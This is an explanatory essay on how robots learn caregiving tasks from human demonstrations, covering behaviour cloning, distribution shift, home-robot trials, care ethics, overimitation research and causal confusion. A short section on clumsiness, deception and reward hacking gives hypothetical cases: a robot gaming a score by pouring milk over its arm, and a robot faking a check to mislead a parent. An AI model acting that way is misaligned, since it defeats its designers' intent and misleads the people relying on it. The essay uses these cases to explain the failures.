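# Imitating the outward form of care without grasping its function

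## How robots learn household help from demonstrations

Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics in which a robot acquires a skill from recordings of people doing it, called demonstrations, so nobody has to program each movement by hand. Companies now rely on this approach to get robots to fold laundry and clear kitchens, and some hope to use it for helping people who need looking after. Care raises a difficulty that laundry mostly does not, because the function of a caring act often depends on facts that a camera doesn't capture. A robot can therefore copy the outward form of the act, the movements in the recording, while missing the facts that make it helpful.

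In a constructed example, a carer (here, the person whose helpful behaviour the robot is to learn) warms a bottle of milk for a baby. She shakes a few drops onto the inside of her wrist and waits a moment. The drops feel lukewarm, so she feeds the baby. If they had stung, she would have stood the bottle in cold water and tried again a minute later. The milk must be cool enough to feed the baby safely, so its coolness is an enabling condition of the feeding. She shakes the drops onto her wrist to find out whether that condition holds.

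A camera on the kitchen shelf records the same half-minute. A hand lifts a bottle out of a warmer and jerks it twice over the other wrist. White drops land on the skin. The hand stays still for about a second, then brings the bottle to the baby's mouth. Milk at 37 °C and milk at 60 °C look much the same in the footage. This carer is good at warming bottles, so the milk is the right temperature on nearly every day the camera runs.

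### How a carer's behaviour reaches a robot

The most direct way to record a demonstration is for a person to operate the robot remotely. Technicians at Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup that rents out humanoid cleaners, wear virtual-reality goggles and look through the robot's cameras, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that for jobs such as making beds, a pilot performs the motions and sensors transmit them to the robot. The resulting data are convenient because they already consist of the robot's own camera images, its joint positions, and the commands that moved it.

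When an operator demonstrates a task through a robot, he doesn't feel what he would if he did it himself. An operator in a headset can make the robot shake a bottle over its own wrist, but the drops land on plastic, so he can't feel how warm the milk is. If he goes on to feed the baby, it is because somebody in the room said the milk was fine, and a log of images and joint angles does not contain that conversation. A headset can log where his head points, which roughly indicates where he is looking, but his intention is recorded only through the movement. The work can also be very uniform. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a "robot puppeteer" who may spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

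A person can also teach a robot by taking hold of its arms and moving them, a method closely related to remote operation. Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, plan a study in which nurses, therapists, relatives and friends who look after older adults teach a pair of robot arms over up to three visits to a house. The planned recordings are unusually rich, though they still leave out heat. They include the paths of the arms, video from the participant's viewpoint and from outside, three-dimensional scans of the objects, written descriptions of the tasks, and sound. The sound could matter because a nurse may say aloud why she is doing something.

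Household demonstrations can be recorded without a robot, which scales far better than operating one remotely. A person does the housework as usual with a camera on the head or chest, or works with a hand-held gripper that carries a camera and logs its own path. *Project Go-Big*, from the Californian robot maker Figure, announced a partnership to collect such data with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. By September 2026, Figure's dataset of human behaviour, Index, was growing by about 35 minutes of recorded experience every second, according to company data reported in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. Some 2,100 people would have to film around the clock to match that rate.

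First-person video shows the drops on the wrist up close, but not how they feel or how hard the fingers squeeze. The video also contains no robot actions, so software has to estimate the movement of the human hand and translate it for a machine with different joints. A hand-held gripper makes that translation easier, but it puts a tool between the person's skin and the thing she is handling.

Passive watching requires the least effort from the carer, who works as usual in view of a robot or in a video posted online. WHIRL, an early system from Carnegie Mellon University, shows how little information such footage can contain. According to ASME's *This Robot Learns by Watching*, the robot watched a person once, paying attention to hands and arms, and compared the room before and after the action. It then tried the movement repeatedly until its own result matched. It learned to open drawers,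 fold shirts and take out the rubbish. It could not judge by sight whether an object was too heavy for its gripper, and its developer still wanted to add touch and sound. In the bottle example, the "before" picture shows a full bottle and a hungry baby, and the "after" picture shows an empty bottle and a fed baby. Neither picture shows the milk's temperature, so a robot that practised until it matched the second picture could do so with scalding milk.

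A robot's sensors also limit what it can learn from demonstrations. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists the inputs of one recent home robot as head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and the sensed position of its own body. This set is generous by current standards, but it doesn't include temperature.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to train a robot from recordings is behaviour cloning. It trains a model to predict what the carer did from what the sensors showed at the time. The robot then uses this model, called a policy, to choose its next action from what it observes. The training is ordinary supervised learning, which is also used to train programs to label photographs.

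Engineers first cut each recording into moments. For every moment $t$ they store a pair $(o_t, a_t)$. The observation $o_t$ holds the camera frames and joint positions, and the action $a_t$ is what the carer or operator did next, written as a movement that the robot could make. At ten moments a second, the half-minute with the bottle yields 300 pairs. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is usually a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers. During training the network takes in $o_t$ and outputs a predicted action, and a loss function measures how far the prediction lies from the recorded action. In its plainest form, over $N$ pairs, the loss is

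$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2 .$$

An optimiser repeatedly adjusts $\theta$ to make $L$ smaller. Engineers then load the finished policy onto the robot. In the home, the policy takes in an observation and outputs an action, the motors carry it out, and a fraction of a second later the cycle starts again. Many newer systems use a more elaborate loss, partly because people do the same chore in different ways and the average of two good movements can be a bad one. These losses also reward a policy for matching what the demonstrators did.

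The loss formula contains an observation, an action and a distance between two actions. It has no term for the carer's reason or for how the baby fared. One policy might always feed after the shake, while another uses a thermometer and feeds only if the milk is cool. On recordings in which the milk was always cool, the two can produce identical actions and therefore have identical losses, so training gives no reason to prefer the careful one. The loss also doesn't distinguish what prompted the carer to act from what merely happened to be in view, which can lead to a fault that researchers call causal confusion.

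For much housework, it hardly matters whether a robot understands the purpose of the movements it copies. If it folds a towel the way a person does, the towel ends up folded even if the robot doesn't know what the person intended.

### Distribution shift and compounding errors

Behaviour cloning has a better-known weakness, which applies to handling towels as much as to caring for babies. The carer's actions determined each next frame in the recordings, but the robot's actions determine it once the policy is running. The carer held the bottle steadily, so the next frame showed a steady bottle. If the robot tips the bottle slightly too far, the next camera image is a little unlike any in the training data. The policy then predicts a little less accurately, and the bottle tips further. A difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use is called a distribution shift,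 and in this case the robot's own actions cause it.

Mistakes can compound quickly. Suppose the policy makes a mistake at one step in a thousand in familiar situations ($\varepsilon = 0.001$), and the chore takes $T = 1{,}000$ steps, a little under two minutes at ten steps a second. If the robot recovers from every mistake at once, it can expect $\varepsilon T = 1$ bad step. In the worst case, it never recovers, and every step from its first mistake onward is bad. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and adding this up over all the steps gives about 368 bad ones. A chore of 100 steps would have about five. As long as $\varepsilon T$ is small, the total is close to $\varepsilon T^2/2$, so doubling the length of a chore roughly quadruples the number of bad steps.

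Real robots fall somewhere between the two cases, depending largely on whether the demonstrations include recoveries from mistakes. Skilled carers seldom fumble, so their recordings contain few recoveries. An operator who takes over when the robot gets stuck can supply some, because he has to recover from the kinds of mistakes the robot makes. Moorman and colleagues note that behaviour cloning approaches "often struggle to generalize" and plan instead to use a statistical model of whole movements, which needs few demonstrations.

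Milk that is too hot is also a distribution shift, but the camera images do not show it. When the bottle slips, the images change and anyone watching can tell that something has gone wrong. When the milk is at 60 °C, the images look the same as in training, so a well-trained policy performs the whole sequence smoothly. Recovery data would help the robot handle slips but would not solve this problem.

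Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal, or reward, that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, and the robot then acts on that goal.

### Vision-language-action models

Until recently, laboratories typically trained a separate policy for each chore. The leading companies now start with one large model and adapt it. Many of these are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction ("put the cups in the sink") and output robot movements. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on many images and texts, then train it further on robot demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (April 2025) introduced one such model, intended to work in homes it had never been in.

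The broad training helps. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, cites a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. A pretrained model, once adapted, matched or beat single-task policies on nearly all tasks. But for harder chores, developers still have to adapt the model with data from the specific task, commonly by imitation again, with a loss of the kind described above. Some firms also use general language models for planning, such as deciding where an object belongs.

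According to 腾讯科技, Figure's latest model, Helix 2.5, started with random weights and was pretrained only on Index, whereas its predecessor was built from an existing vision-language model. So anything Helix 2.5 has learned about how homes work comes from recordings of people moving about in them, plus some further data for each chore.

### Home robots in late 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain judged that laundry folding and tidying were the household tasks closest to real use. Transfer to new homes was essentially untested for the other chores they examined, including cooking and kitchen cleaning. On 17 September, Figure published the year's largest result from unfamiliar homes, a test of Helix 2.5 in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials (56%) of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*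 (2026). A model without the Index pretraining completed 9%, as Salvador also reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026).

These are the company's own numbers, but the rules were strict. According to 腾讯科技, the robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys, a partly finished task earned nothing, and a single safety intervention by a human counted as failure. The robots had practised the three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new to them. An onlooker can check success in all three by eye once the robot has finished. This makes the chores good tests of outward form in an unfamiliar house, but they don't test whether a robot can meet a condition that is not visible, such as the right temperature for milk.

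GigaAI unveiled its SeeLight S1 on 20 May 2026, and the first 100 robots went into household testing in China, according to Shen and Du (2026) in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*. In a model apartment in Wuhan, one robot fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes, after less than a month of training on site. Heating food and handing it to someone matches the bottle example except for the wrist test. GigaAI planned to open trials to homes with children and elderly residents in the third quarter. Shen and Du add that people who have tried robot housekeeping report that robots spilled water and took more than five minutes to tidy four books.

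Paid services exist, though people do much of the work. Tau opened its cleaning service to selected applicants at the end of July 2026, at $30 an hour. Its chief executive, Alexander Koch, said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, so a person operates it with AI assistance. In August he told CBS News that humans still mostly directed where it vacuumed. Newsroom America reports that by November his cofounder, Cornelia Weinzierl, said the robot could vacuum and mop without help. By then the company had done only a couple of hundred cleanings, and it charged $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit. On a reporter's first booking, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. On the second, it cleaned but left taps dripping.

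The company 1X is following a similar path with its humanoid, NEO. Fortune (2025) noted that NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously for a Wall Street Journal reporter in 2025, and an employee in a headset was to step in for complicated chores. As of July 2026, 1X planned to make its first deliveries to American homes late that year, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with operators steering the robot at the start (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) found in October that no robot could yet reliably handle even the whole laundry process, from basket to ironing.

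None of these trials or services has a robot feeding a baby. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News, "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby." He was thinking of heavy machines that fall over and thrash about as they get up. For now, Tau's technicians watch for such dangers and can make a robot lie down. The cleanings they supervise also supply its training data. "Initially, they will be trained to imitate human performance," Koch said of the robots. He expects to phase the technicians out around 2028 or 2029.

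## What it means to copy a caring act without its function

The outward form of a caring act is the sequence of movements and words an onlooker could see and hear. In bottle-feeding, the carer warms the bottle, tests the milk on their wrist, and brings the bottle to the baby's mouth, perhaps murmuring to the baby along the way. The function of the act is what it does for the person receiving care, which here is to fill the baby's stomach without burning the baby. The form achieves this only if the necessary conditions are met. For example, the milk must be fresh and cool enough, and the baby must be awake enough to swallow.

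Psychologists who study copying often separate how a person did something from what the person achieved, and *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* distinguishes an action's form from its intended outcome in this way. Part of what a carer achieves is preventing harm, so the function of a caring act is more than its visible result. For example, a recording of a successful feed doesn't show the burn that the carer prevented.

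### A behavioural definition of grasping the function

For judging a household robot, a behavioural definition is the most useful. A robot grasps the function of an act if its action changes in the right way when the enabling condition changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. Let $e = 1$ when the milk is cool enough and $e = 0$ when it is too hot. Let $d$ stand for details that make no difference to the baby, such as the colour of the bottle or the pattern on the kitchen tiles. If $A(e,d)$ is the robot's decision, the definition requires

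$$A(1,d) = \text{feed}, \qquad A(0,d) = \text{hold back} \qquad \text{for every } d.$$

Holding back includes cooling the bottle in cold water and testing it again. The definition concerns the decision rather than the path of the arm, which should change a little with a taller bottle.

No real robot will satisfy this definition in every conceivable kitchen, so in practice the definition applies by degrees and over a stated range of situations. Suppose one robot feeds 99 times out of 100 when the milk is cool and 97 times out of 100 when it is hot. Temperature changes its behavior by only two percentage points, so it has copied the form and almost none of the function. Another robot feeds 95 times out of 100 when the milk is cool and once out of 100 when it is hot. This robot is far better at caring, although it is slightly less reliable at feeding. Paired tests can measure this difference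 by changing one fact at a time.

A robot that shakes drops of milk onto its wrist but has no heat sensor doesn't meet the definition unless it learns the temperature some other way, because it would feed a baby milk at 60 °C as readily as at 37 °C. Adding a language model that correctly explains the purpose of the shake wouldn't help, because the explanation has no effect on the feeding. A robot that never shakes the bottle but reads a thermometer in the milk and waits when the reading is too high does meet the definition, even though it omits the most recognisable part of the form. So does a robot that holds out the bottle for a parent to test and acts on the reply.

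Speech can also be copied without its function. Suppose a robot that helps an elderly man out of his chair learned from recordings in which carers ask "are you all right?" before they lift, and nearly everyone says yes. The robot asks, pauses for about as long as the carers did, and lifts. If the man says that his hip hurts, or doesn't answer at all, it lifts him anyway. Its microphone picks up any reply, but its policy doesn't use it. People often ask this question out of courtesy, expecting no real answer, and the courtesy may be comforting in itself, but a human carer still stops if the person cries out in pain.

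A robot that always waits never burns anyone, so a company that counted only burns would give it a perfect score. It still fails, because it keeps waiting when the milk is cool and the baby is hungry. If a robot waited only when it couldn't find out the temperature, engineers could make it useful by giving it a thermometer, but that wouldn't help a robot that always waits.

### The objection that understanding is more than behaviour

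Many philosophers would deny that any pattern of behaviour amounts to understanding. John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), imagined a man in a room who gives good answers to questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for shuffling symbols, without understanding any of them. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up ready-made replies in an enormous list. By the same reasoning, a robot might feed a baby and wait at the right moments without any idea of what a burn is or why it would matter to the baby.

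The objection may well be correct, but we can judge whether the robot is safe without settling it. A robot that feeds a baby hot milk is unsafe under any theory of mind, because the milk's temperature and the robot's decision to feed determine whether the baby gets scalded. People already trust kettles to switch themselves off without believing that kettles understand boiling.

The objection is stronger when a robot passes its tests. Testers can try only a limited number of bottles, and a robot that worked like Block's machine could have the right response stored for each of those bottles and none for the next. So it matters how a robot produces its behaviour, because the mechanism is evidence of how the robot will behave in situations nobody has tested. Engineers can investigate the mechanism without agreeing on what understanding is.

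### What care ethics adds to the function

So far, the function of the feed has been to deliver milk without causing a burn. Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another, gives a fuller account. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto named four elements of good care. Attentiveness means noticing a need. Responsibility means taking it on oneself to see that the need is met. Competence means actually meeting it, and responsiveness means taking account of how the person receiving the care reacts.

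All four apply to the bottle example. The carer notices that the baby is crying from hunger rather than a wet nappy. She takes charge of the feed and remains answerable if it goes badly. The wrist test is part of competence. Once the baby is drinking, she watches for a turned head or a cough and stops if either happens. Tronto's account therefore adds enabling conditions beyond the milk's temperature, and some of them can fail halfway through the act. A robot that tested the milk perfectly but kept the teat in a choking baby's mouth would have failed to grasp one of them.

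Tronto treated competence as a moral matter and not just a technical one. Her example is a teacher in a poorly funded school who has to teach mathematics without knowing any. He may mean well, and the school can say it has provided a teacher, but the pupils' need goes unmet. A care robot with a gentle voice and a convincing wrist-shake could likewise leave a family's need unmet while appearing to provide care.

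In *Designing Robots for Care* (2013), the robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe turned Tronto's four elements into a way of assessing designs. An assessor describes the setting, the care practice, the people involved and the type of robot, then works out how each element would show up with the robot in place. Van Wynsberghe compared a robot that lifts a patient by itself with a powered suit that a nurse wears to take the strain off her back. Both get the patient out of bed, but with the suit the nurse still touches the patient, can see the patient wince and remains responsible for the lift. Moving the body is only part of the function, because lifting is also one of the moments when a nurse finds out how a patient is doing.

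The behavioural definition works for attentiveness, competence and responsiveness, since each consists largely of acting differently when some fact about the person is different. It fits responsibility badly. A robot can call for help when a task is beyond its abilities, but it can't be held accountable for burning someone, so responsibility stays with the people who build it, sell it and switch it on.

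Fieldwork in care homes suggests how much these conditions vary between people. Stegner and Mutlu (2022), in *Designing for Caregiving*, observed and interviewed seven caregivers at a senior living facility in the American Midwest. They recommended, among other things, that robots adapt to what each resident can do and give feedback to everyone involved. Fastening all of a man's buttons may be the right help when his hands are stiff, but on a better day the same movements take away something he could have done himself.

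### Why people copy steps that do nothing

People also copy form without function, and psychologists have studied this for two decades. They distinguish imitation, which is copying how someone did something, from emulation, which is pursuing the same result by any means that works. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes an experiment that tested when learners use each.

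Horner and Whiten built two identical puzzle boxes, one clear and one opaque. A demonstrator knocked a bolt off the top of the box and poked a rod into the hole beneath it. Then she opened a door at the front, put the rod in there and pulled out a reward. Only the actions at the front mattered. A barrier under the top hole kept the rod from reaching the reward, and the clear box made this visible. The learners were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. Each tried both boxes, and half started with the opaque one. They counted how many of each learner's rod insertions went into the useless top hole. The medians were as follows.

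| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless poking when the box was opaque, but nearly all of them dropped it when the box was clear. Those that began with the clear box mostly left the poking out with the opaque one too. Two further experiments supported the idea that they were using what they saw. The same animals usually picked a rake that could touch the food over one that couldn't (median 80% correct), and usually avoided a rake whose path was blocked by a transparent barrier (75%). The children kept poking the top hole with both boxes, even though the experimenter had told them they could get the sticker however they liked and had left the room.

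A four-year-old can do worse than a chimpanzee at leaving out an adult's pointless steps. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argued that this happens because children can't help treating an adult's deliberate actions as causes. They first trained 63 children to spot pointless steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for calling those steps silly. The children then watched the same adult open unfamiliar, largely transparent objects with some pointless steps mixed in. They still copied those steps, and their odds of performing them were 5 to 147 times those of children who had not watched, depending on the object. In a follow-up, the experimenter told children to do only what they had to, and the copying did not fall significantly.

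Children copied the pointless step less when it took place on a separate object, unconnected to the one holding the toy. If copying were just a social game, this separation shouldn't have mattered. Lyons and colleagues concluded that the children had come to believe the useless steps were necessary, except when that would have meant one object moving another without touching it.

The rival explanation is that children copy for social reasons: to be like the adult, or because they take the demonstration as the proper way to do it. During piloting, children in Horner and Whiten's study told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, gave 94 children aged five to eight objects too simple to misunderstand, such as a clip-top box whose lid the demonstrator tapped twice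 before opening it. The children copied many of the taps and strokes, and were more likely to copy the actions they rated as silly. The older children copied more from a person in the room than from a video. A mistaken belief about how a box opens can't easily explain these results.

Neither explanation covers everything. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed 54 studies in *'Over-imitation'* and found that some children copied steps they plainly knew were useless, while others, when left alone, tended to skip steps that couldn't possibly have moved the reward. Adults also copy useless steps, even without an audience. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo and had a researcher, posing as a visitor, add useless steps while opening it. Of 100 people who had seen her do it, 84 copied some or all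 of those steps. Only 18 of 121 people who hadn't seen her performed any of them.

Such experiments can show only so much about care. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, point out that the vast majority use puzzle boxes and that most have a goal anyone can see. In contrast, no one can see whether a bottle of milk is cool enough. The consequences of copying also differ. A child who pokes the wrong hole loses only a few seconds because the extra step never had a function, whereas the wrist test has a function that the robot's copy loses.

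Still, the studies bear on robots in two ways. First, the children in Marsh and colleagues' study knew which taps were silly and tapped anyway, so an observer can't tell from copying alone whether someone has missed the function of an act. The observer has to change the situation and see what they do. Second, the chimpanzees' strategy doesn't solve the problem. They could leave out the useless steps because the clear box showed them how the reward came out. The temperature of milk can't be seen, so it is closer to the opaque box. A robot that pursues the visible result, as Carnegie Mellon's WHIRL did, has no reason to keep the wrist test, since the bottle empties just as well without it.

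### When blind copying protects people

There is a serious case for copying steps without knowing their purpose. The best-known example is processing cassava, a starchy root whose bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. In a book chapter excerpted in University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, the evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon process the roots. They scrape, grate and wash them to separate the liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

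Henrich asks what would happen if a mother decided to think for herself about the work of preparing cassava. She might reason that its purpose is to remove the bitter taste, and find by experiment that boiling does it. Her family would feel fine at first, but years later they could develop goitres, nerve damage or paralysis, and nobody would connect the illness with the change in cooking. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* supports him, reporting that boiling, baking or frying the fresh roots usually leaves half or more of the cyanide behind. Under the behavioural definition, the mother has picked the wrong enabling condition, because she makes sure that the cassava isn't bitter rather than that it isn't poisonous.

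Researchers dispute how blind the copying is. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, observe that the most laborious steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. They asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the field research, about the final two-day wait. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer, and that the wait is "costly in time, but not effort". Tukanoan cooks may therefore have a good reason for waiting that has nothing to do with cyanide. Finding a workable method may not have taken thousands of years, either. Cassava reached Africa in the sixteenth century, and Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and Jackson (2022), in *Improving Safety of Cassava Products*, write that rural people there soon learned to remove the toxins by drying and fermenting the roots.

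Mercier and Morin's point weakens the claim that people follow tradition on faith, but the part that matters for robots still holds. Washing and fermenting make the food safer even if the cook has no idea that the procedure removes cyanide. These steps bring about the enabling condition, whereas the wrist test is only used to check whether it holds. Shaking drops onto a wrist doesn't cool the milk left in the bottle. Blind copying can preserve the benefit of a step that brings about the condition, but copying a check achieves nothing unless the result affects what happens next.

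A robot that copied a different routine, standing every bottle in cold water for five minutes, would often be safe without sensing anything, but only within limits. Suppose five minutes in running water at 15 °C cools milk from 60 °C to 37 °C. By Newton's law of cooling, five minutes in that water always reduces the temperature gap between milk and water to the same fraction of its starting size, here 22/45. If somebody has left the warmer on too high and the milk starts at 90 °C, it will still be about 52 °C after five minutes. A carer who felt a few drops of the milk would cool it for longer.

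Cassava recipes have the same kind of limits. *Konzo*, a review of the paralytic disease linked to cassava, notes that the poison content of a given variety rises when the plants are short of water. In September 2017, people in the Kasese district of Uganda fell ill a few hours after eating a dish made from cassava flour. *Outbreak of Cyanide Poisoning Caused by Consumption of Cassava Flour* traced the flour to a single wholesaler, and laboratory tests found high levels of cyanide-releasing compounds. A household that cooked this flour the way it always cooked cassava flour could still have been poisoned.

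Blind copying is therefore a reasonable bet when the copied steps are enough to produce the safe condition, when people have used the whole procedure long enough for its failures to show, and when the present case resembles past ones. It becomes dangerous when conditions move outside the range the procedure can handle, or when the carer kept things safe by checking and responding, as carers often do. The routine a robot learns from recordings also lacks the long trial that a traditional recipe has had, because it has only been tested with the carer performing it.

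### Clumsiness, deception and reward hacking

A burned baby could result from several different faults, which need different repairs. One fault is clumsiness, as when a robot measures the temperature correctly, waits for the milk to cool, and then knocks the bottle over. The robot followed the enabling condition but made a mistake in the movement. Practice and better motors help with that, but they don't fix a robot that smoothly feeds a baby milk at 60 °C. They may even make matters worse, because a fluent performance looks more trustworthy.

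Copying is also different from deception. A robot would deceive a parent if it had registered that the milk was hot and did the wrist test to make her think otherwise. The copying robot has neither that information nor that aim. It may still mislead her just as thoroughly, because people reasonably take a wrist test as a sign that somebody has checked the milk. A copied check can therefore be more dangerous than no check, since a parent who would have tested the bottle herself might not bother after seeing the robot do it.

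Reward hacking happens when a system that learns by maximising a score raises it in a way its designers never intended. If they gave points for drops on the wrist and an empty bottle, a robot might learn to pour the milk over its arm and into the sink. That would look nothing like a carer feeding a baby, and the designers would have to fix the score. The copying robot does look like a carer, because it follows the demonstrations as closely as its joints allow, and it gives the right result whenever the milk is cool.

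## Acting on the wrong cue: causal confusion

A robot can have the information it needs and still act on the wrong part of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical car. Two networks of identical design learn to drive by behaviour cloning from the same recordings. The first sees the road and the dashboard, while the second sees the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the human driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver presses the brake, so in the recordings the driver is nearly always braking when the light is on. The first network learns to brake when it sees the light, but the light only comes on once somebody has braked, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

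Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of what caused it. The characteristic symptom is that the policy performs worse when given more information. For example, covering the dashboard improves a policy's driving, even though the dashboard shows nothing false.

### The bib and the moving arm

The same fault could arise in the bottle example. Suppose the warmer displays the milk's temperature and the robot's cameras can read it. On one day in ten, the display shows that the milk is too hot, and the carer cools the bottle before going on. She ties on the baby's bib only once she is satisfied with the milk, so in the recordings she always feeds the baby when the bib is on. The bib predicts her next action slightly better than the display does, because for a few seconds each day the display already reads 37 °C while she is still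 tying the bib.

A policy trained on these recordings can learn to feed whenever the bib is on. This works until the baby's grandfather ties the bib on early, while the display reads 60 °C. The bib doesn't affect whether the milk is safe, so a robot that feeds because of it has not grasped the function of the wrist test. Here the robot can see the real cause, and the recordings include days when the milk was hot, so the error doesn't come from a missing sensor or uniform recordings.

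The movement of the robot's own arm is another misleading cue. Once the carer has started moving the bottle towards the baby, she nearly always carries on, so her last movement is the best predictor of her next one. A policy that receives the robot's joint readings can therefore learn to continue whatever the arm is already doing. If the display jumped to 60 °C halfway through the movement, the carer would stop, but a robot with this policy would still bring the bottle to the baby's mouth.

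### Why prediction error doesn't reveal the mistake

Engineers usually check a cloned policy on held-out demonstrations, recordings they kept out of training. This catches a policy that has memorised its training data but misses the bib mistake, because the same carer made the held-out recordings and tied the bib on at the same point in them.

De Haan and colleagues explain the problem with a causal diagram. Arrows run from what was visible and what the carer did at the previous moment, $(o_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, to every part of the present observation $o_t$, including the display and the bib. Another arrow runs from the display to her present action $a_t$, because she acts on the temperature, but none runs from the bib to $a_t$. The bib and the feeding still occur together because both follow from the same past. The milk was already fine a few seconds ago, so she tied on the bib then and feeds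 now.

An intervention would expose the difference. If somebody else tied on the bib at random, the carer would feed straight away only on the nine days in ten when the milk was cool enough. In the notation of causal inference, where $\text{do}(\cdot)$ means setting something by hand and not just observing it,

$$P(\text{feed} \mid \text{bib on}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{feed} \mid \text{do}(\text{bib on})) = 0.9 .$$

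Held-out recordings can only measure the first quantity. Once the robot is in use, its own actions and people's help determine when the bib goes on, so the robot's safety depends on the second quantity. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can be correct on such "do" questions only if it has learned which inputs cause the action.

Prediction error can even favour the worse policy. Suppose a half-minute recording has 300 moments, and at each one the carer either holds back or feeds, switching only once. A policy that always repeats her previous action is wrong only at the switch. A policy that reads the temperature display but misreads it 1% of the time is wrong at about three moments, so it looks worse, even though only it responds to the temperature.

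### The 2019 experiments

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on standard simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot hops forward. They also used the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two policies with the same network design on the same demonstrations, but one policy also received the demonstrator's previous action. It received this as an extra input number in MountainCar and Hopper, and as a small symbol on the screen in the Atari games. When that policy ran after training, it received its own last action instead.

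Policies trained with and without the previous action as an input both reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. The policies that didn't see the previous action approached the demonstrator's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that did needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had lower error on held-out data but scored fewer points.

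The researchers planted the misleading cue in these experiments on purpose, so the results show that causal confusion can happen but not how often. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues reproduced Wang and colleagues' results for driving policies in the realistic-looking video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One policy also received the car's recent path. Perplexity measures prediction error on held-out data, so lower is better.

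| Policy | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the driver better but drove little more than half as far as the one without it. The distance is more convincing than the counts of interventions and collisions, which varied a lot. An engineer might well include a car's recent path as an input, since it shows how fast the car is going.

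### Searching for the right inputs

If a policy fails because it uses the wrong inputs, one remedy is to find out which inputs it should use. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible subsets. De Haan and colleagues avoided training a separate network for each by training one network to cope with all of them. At every training step they drew a random list $G$ of ones and zeros, one for each input, and blanked out the inputs marked zero. The network received the remaining inputs along with the list itself:

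$$\pi_G(o) = f_\phi([\,o \odot G,\; G\,]),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each input by its one or zero. Choosing a particular $G$ afterwards gives a policy that uses only those inputs. With the display and the bib as the only inputs, the single network would contain four policies: one that uses both, one that uses only the display, one that uses only the bib, and one that uses neither.

The recordings alone can't show which policy is right, so the engineers next gather new evidence in one of two ways. The first is to ask the expert. They run the mixture of policies, pick out the situations where the policies disagree most, and ask her what she would do there. One such situation would be a baby in a bib beside a display reading 60 °C, since the bib policy feeds and the display policy waits. The expert would say to wait, which is evidence against the bib policy.

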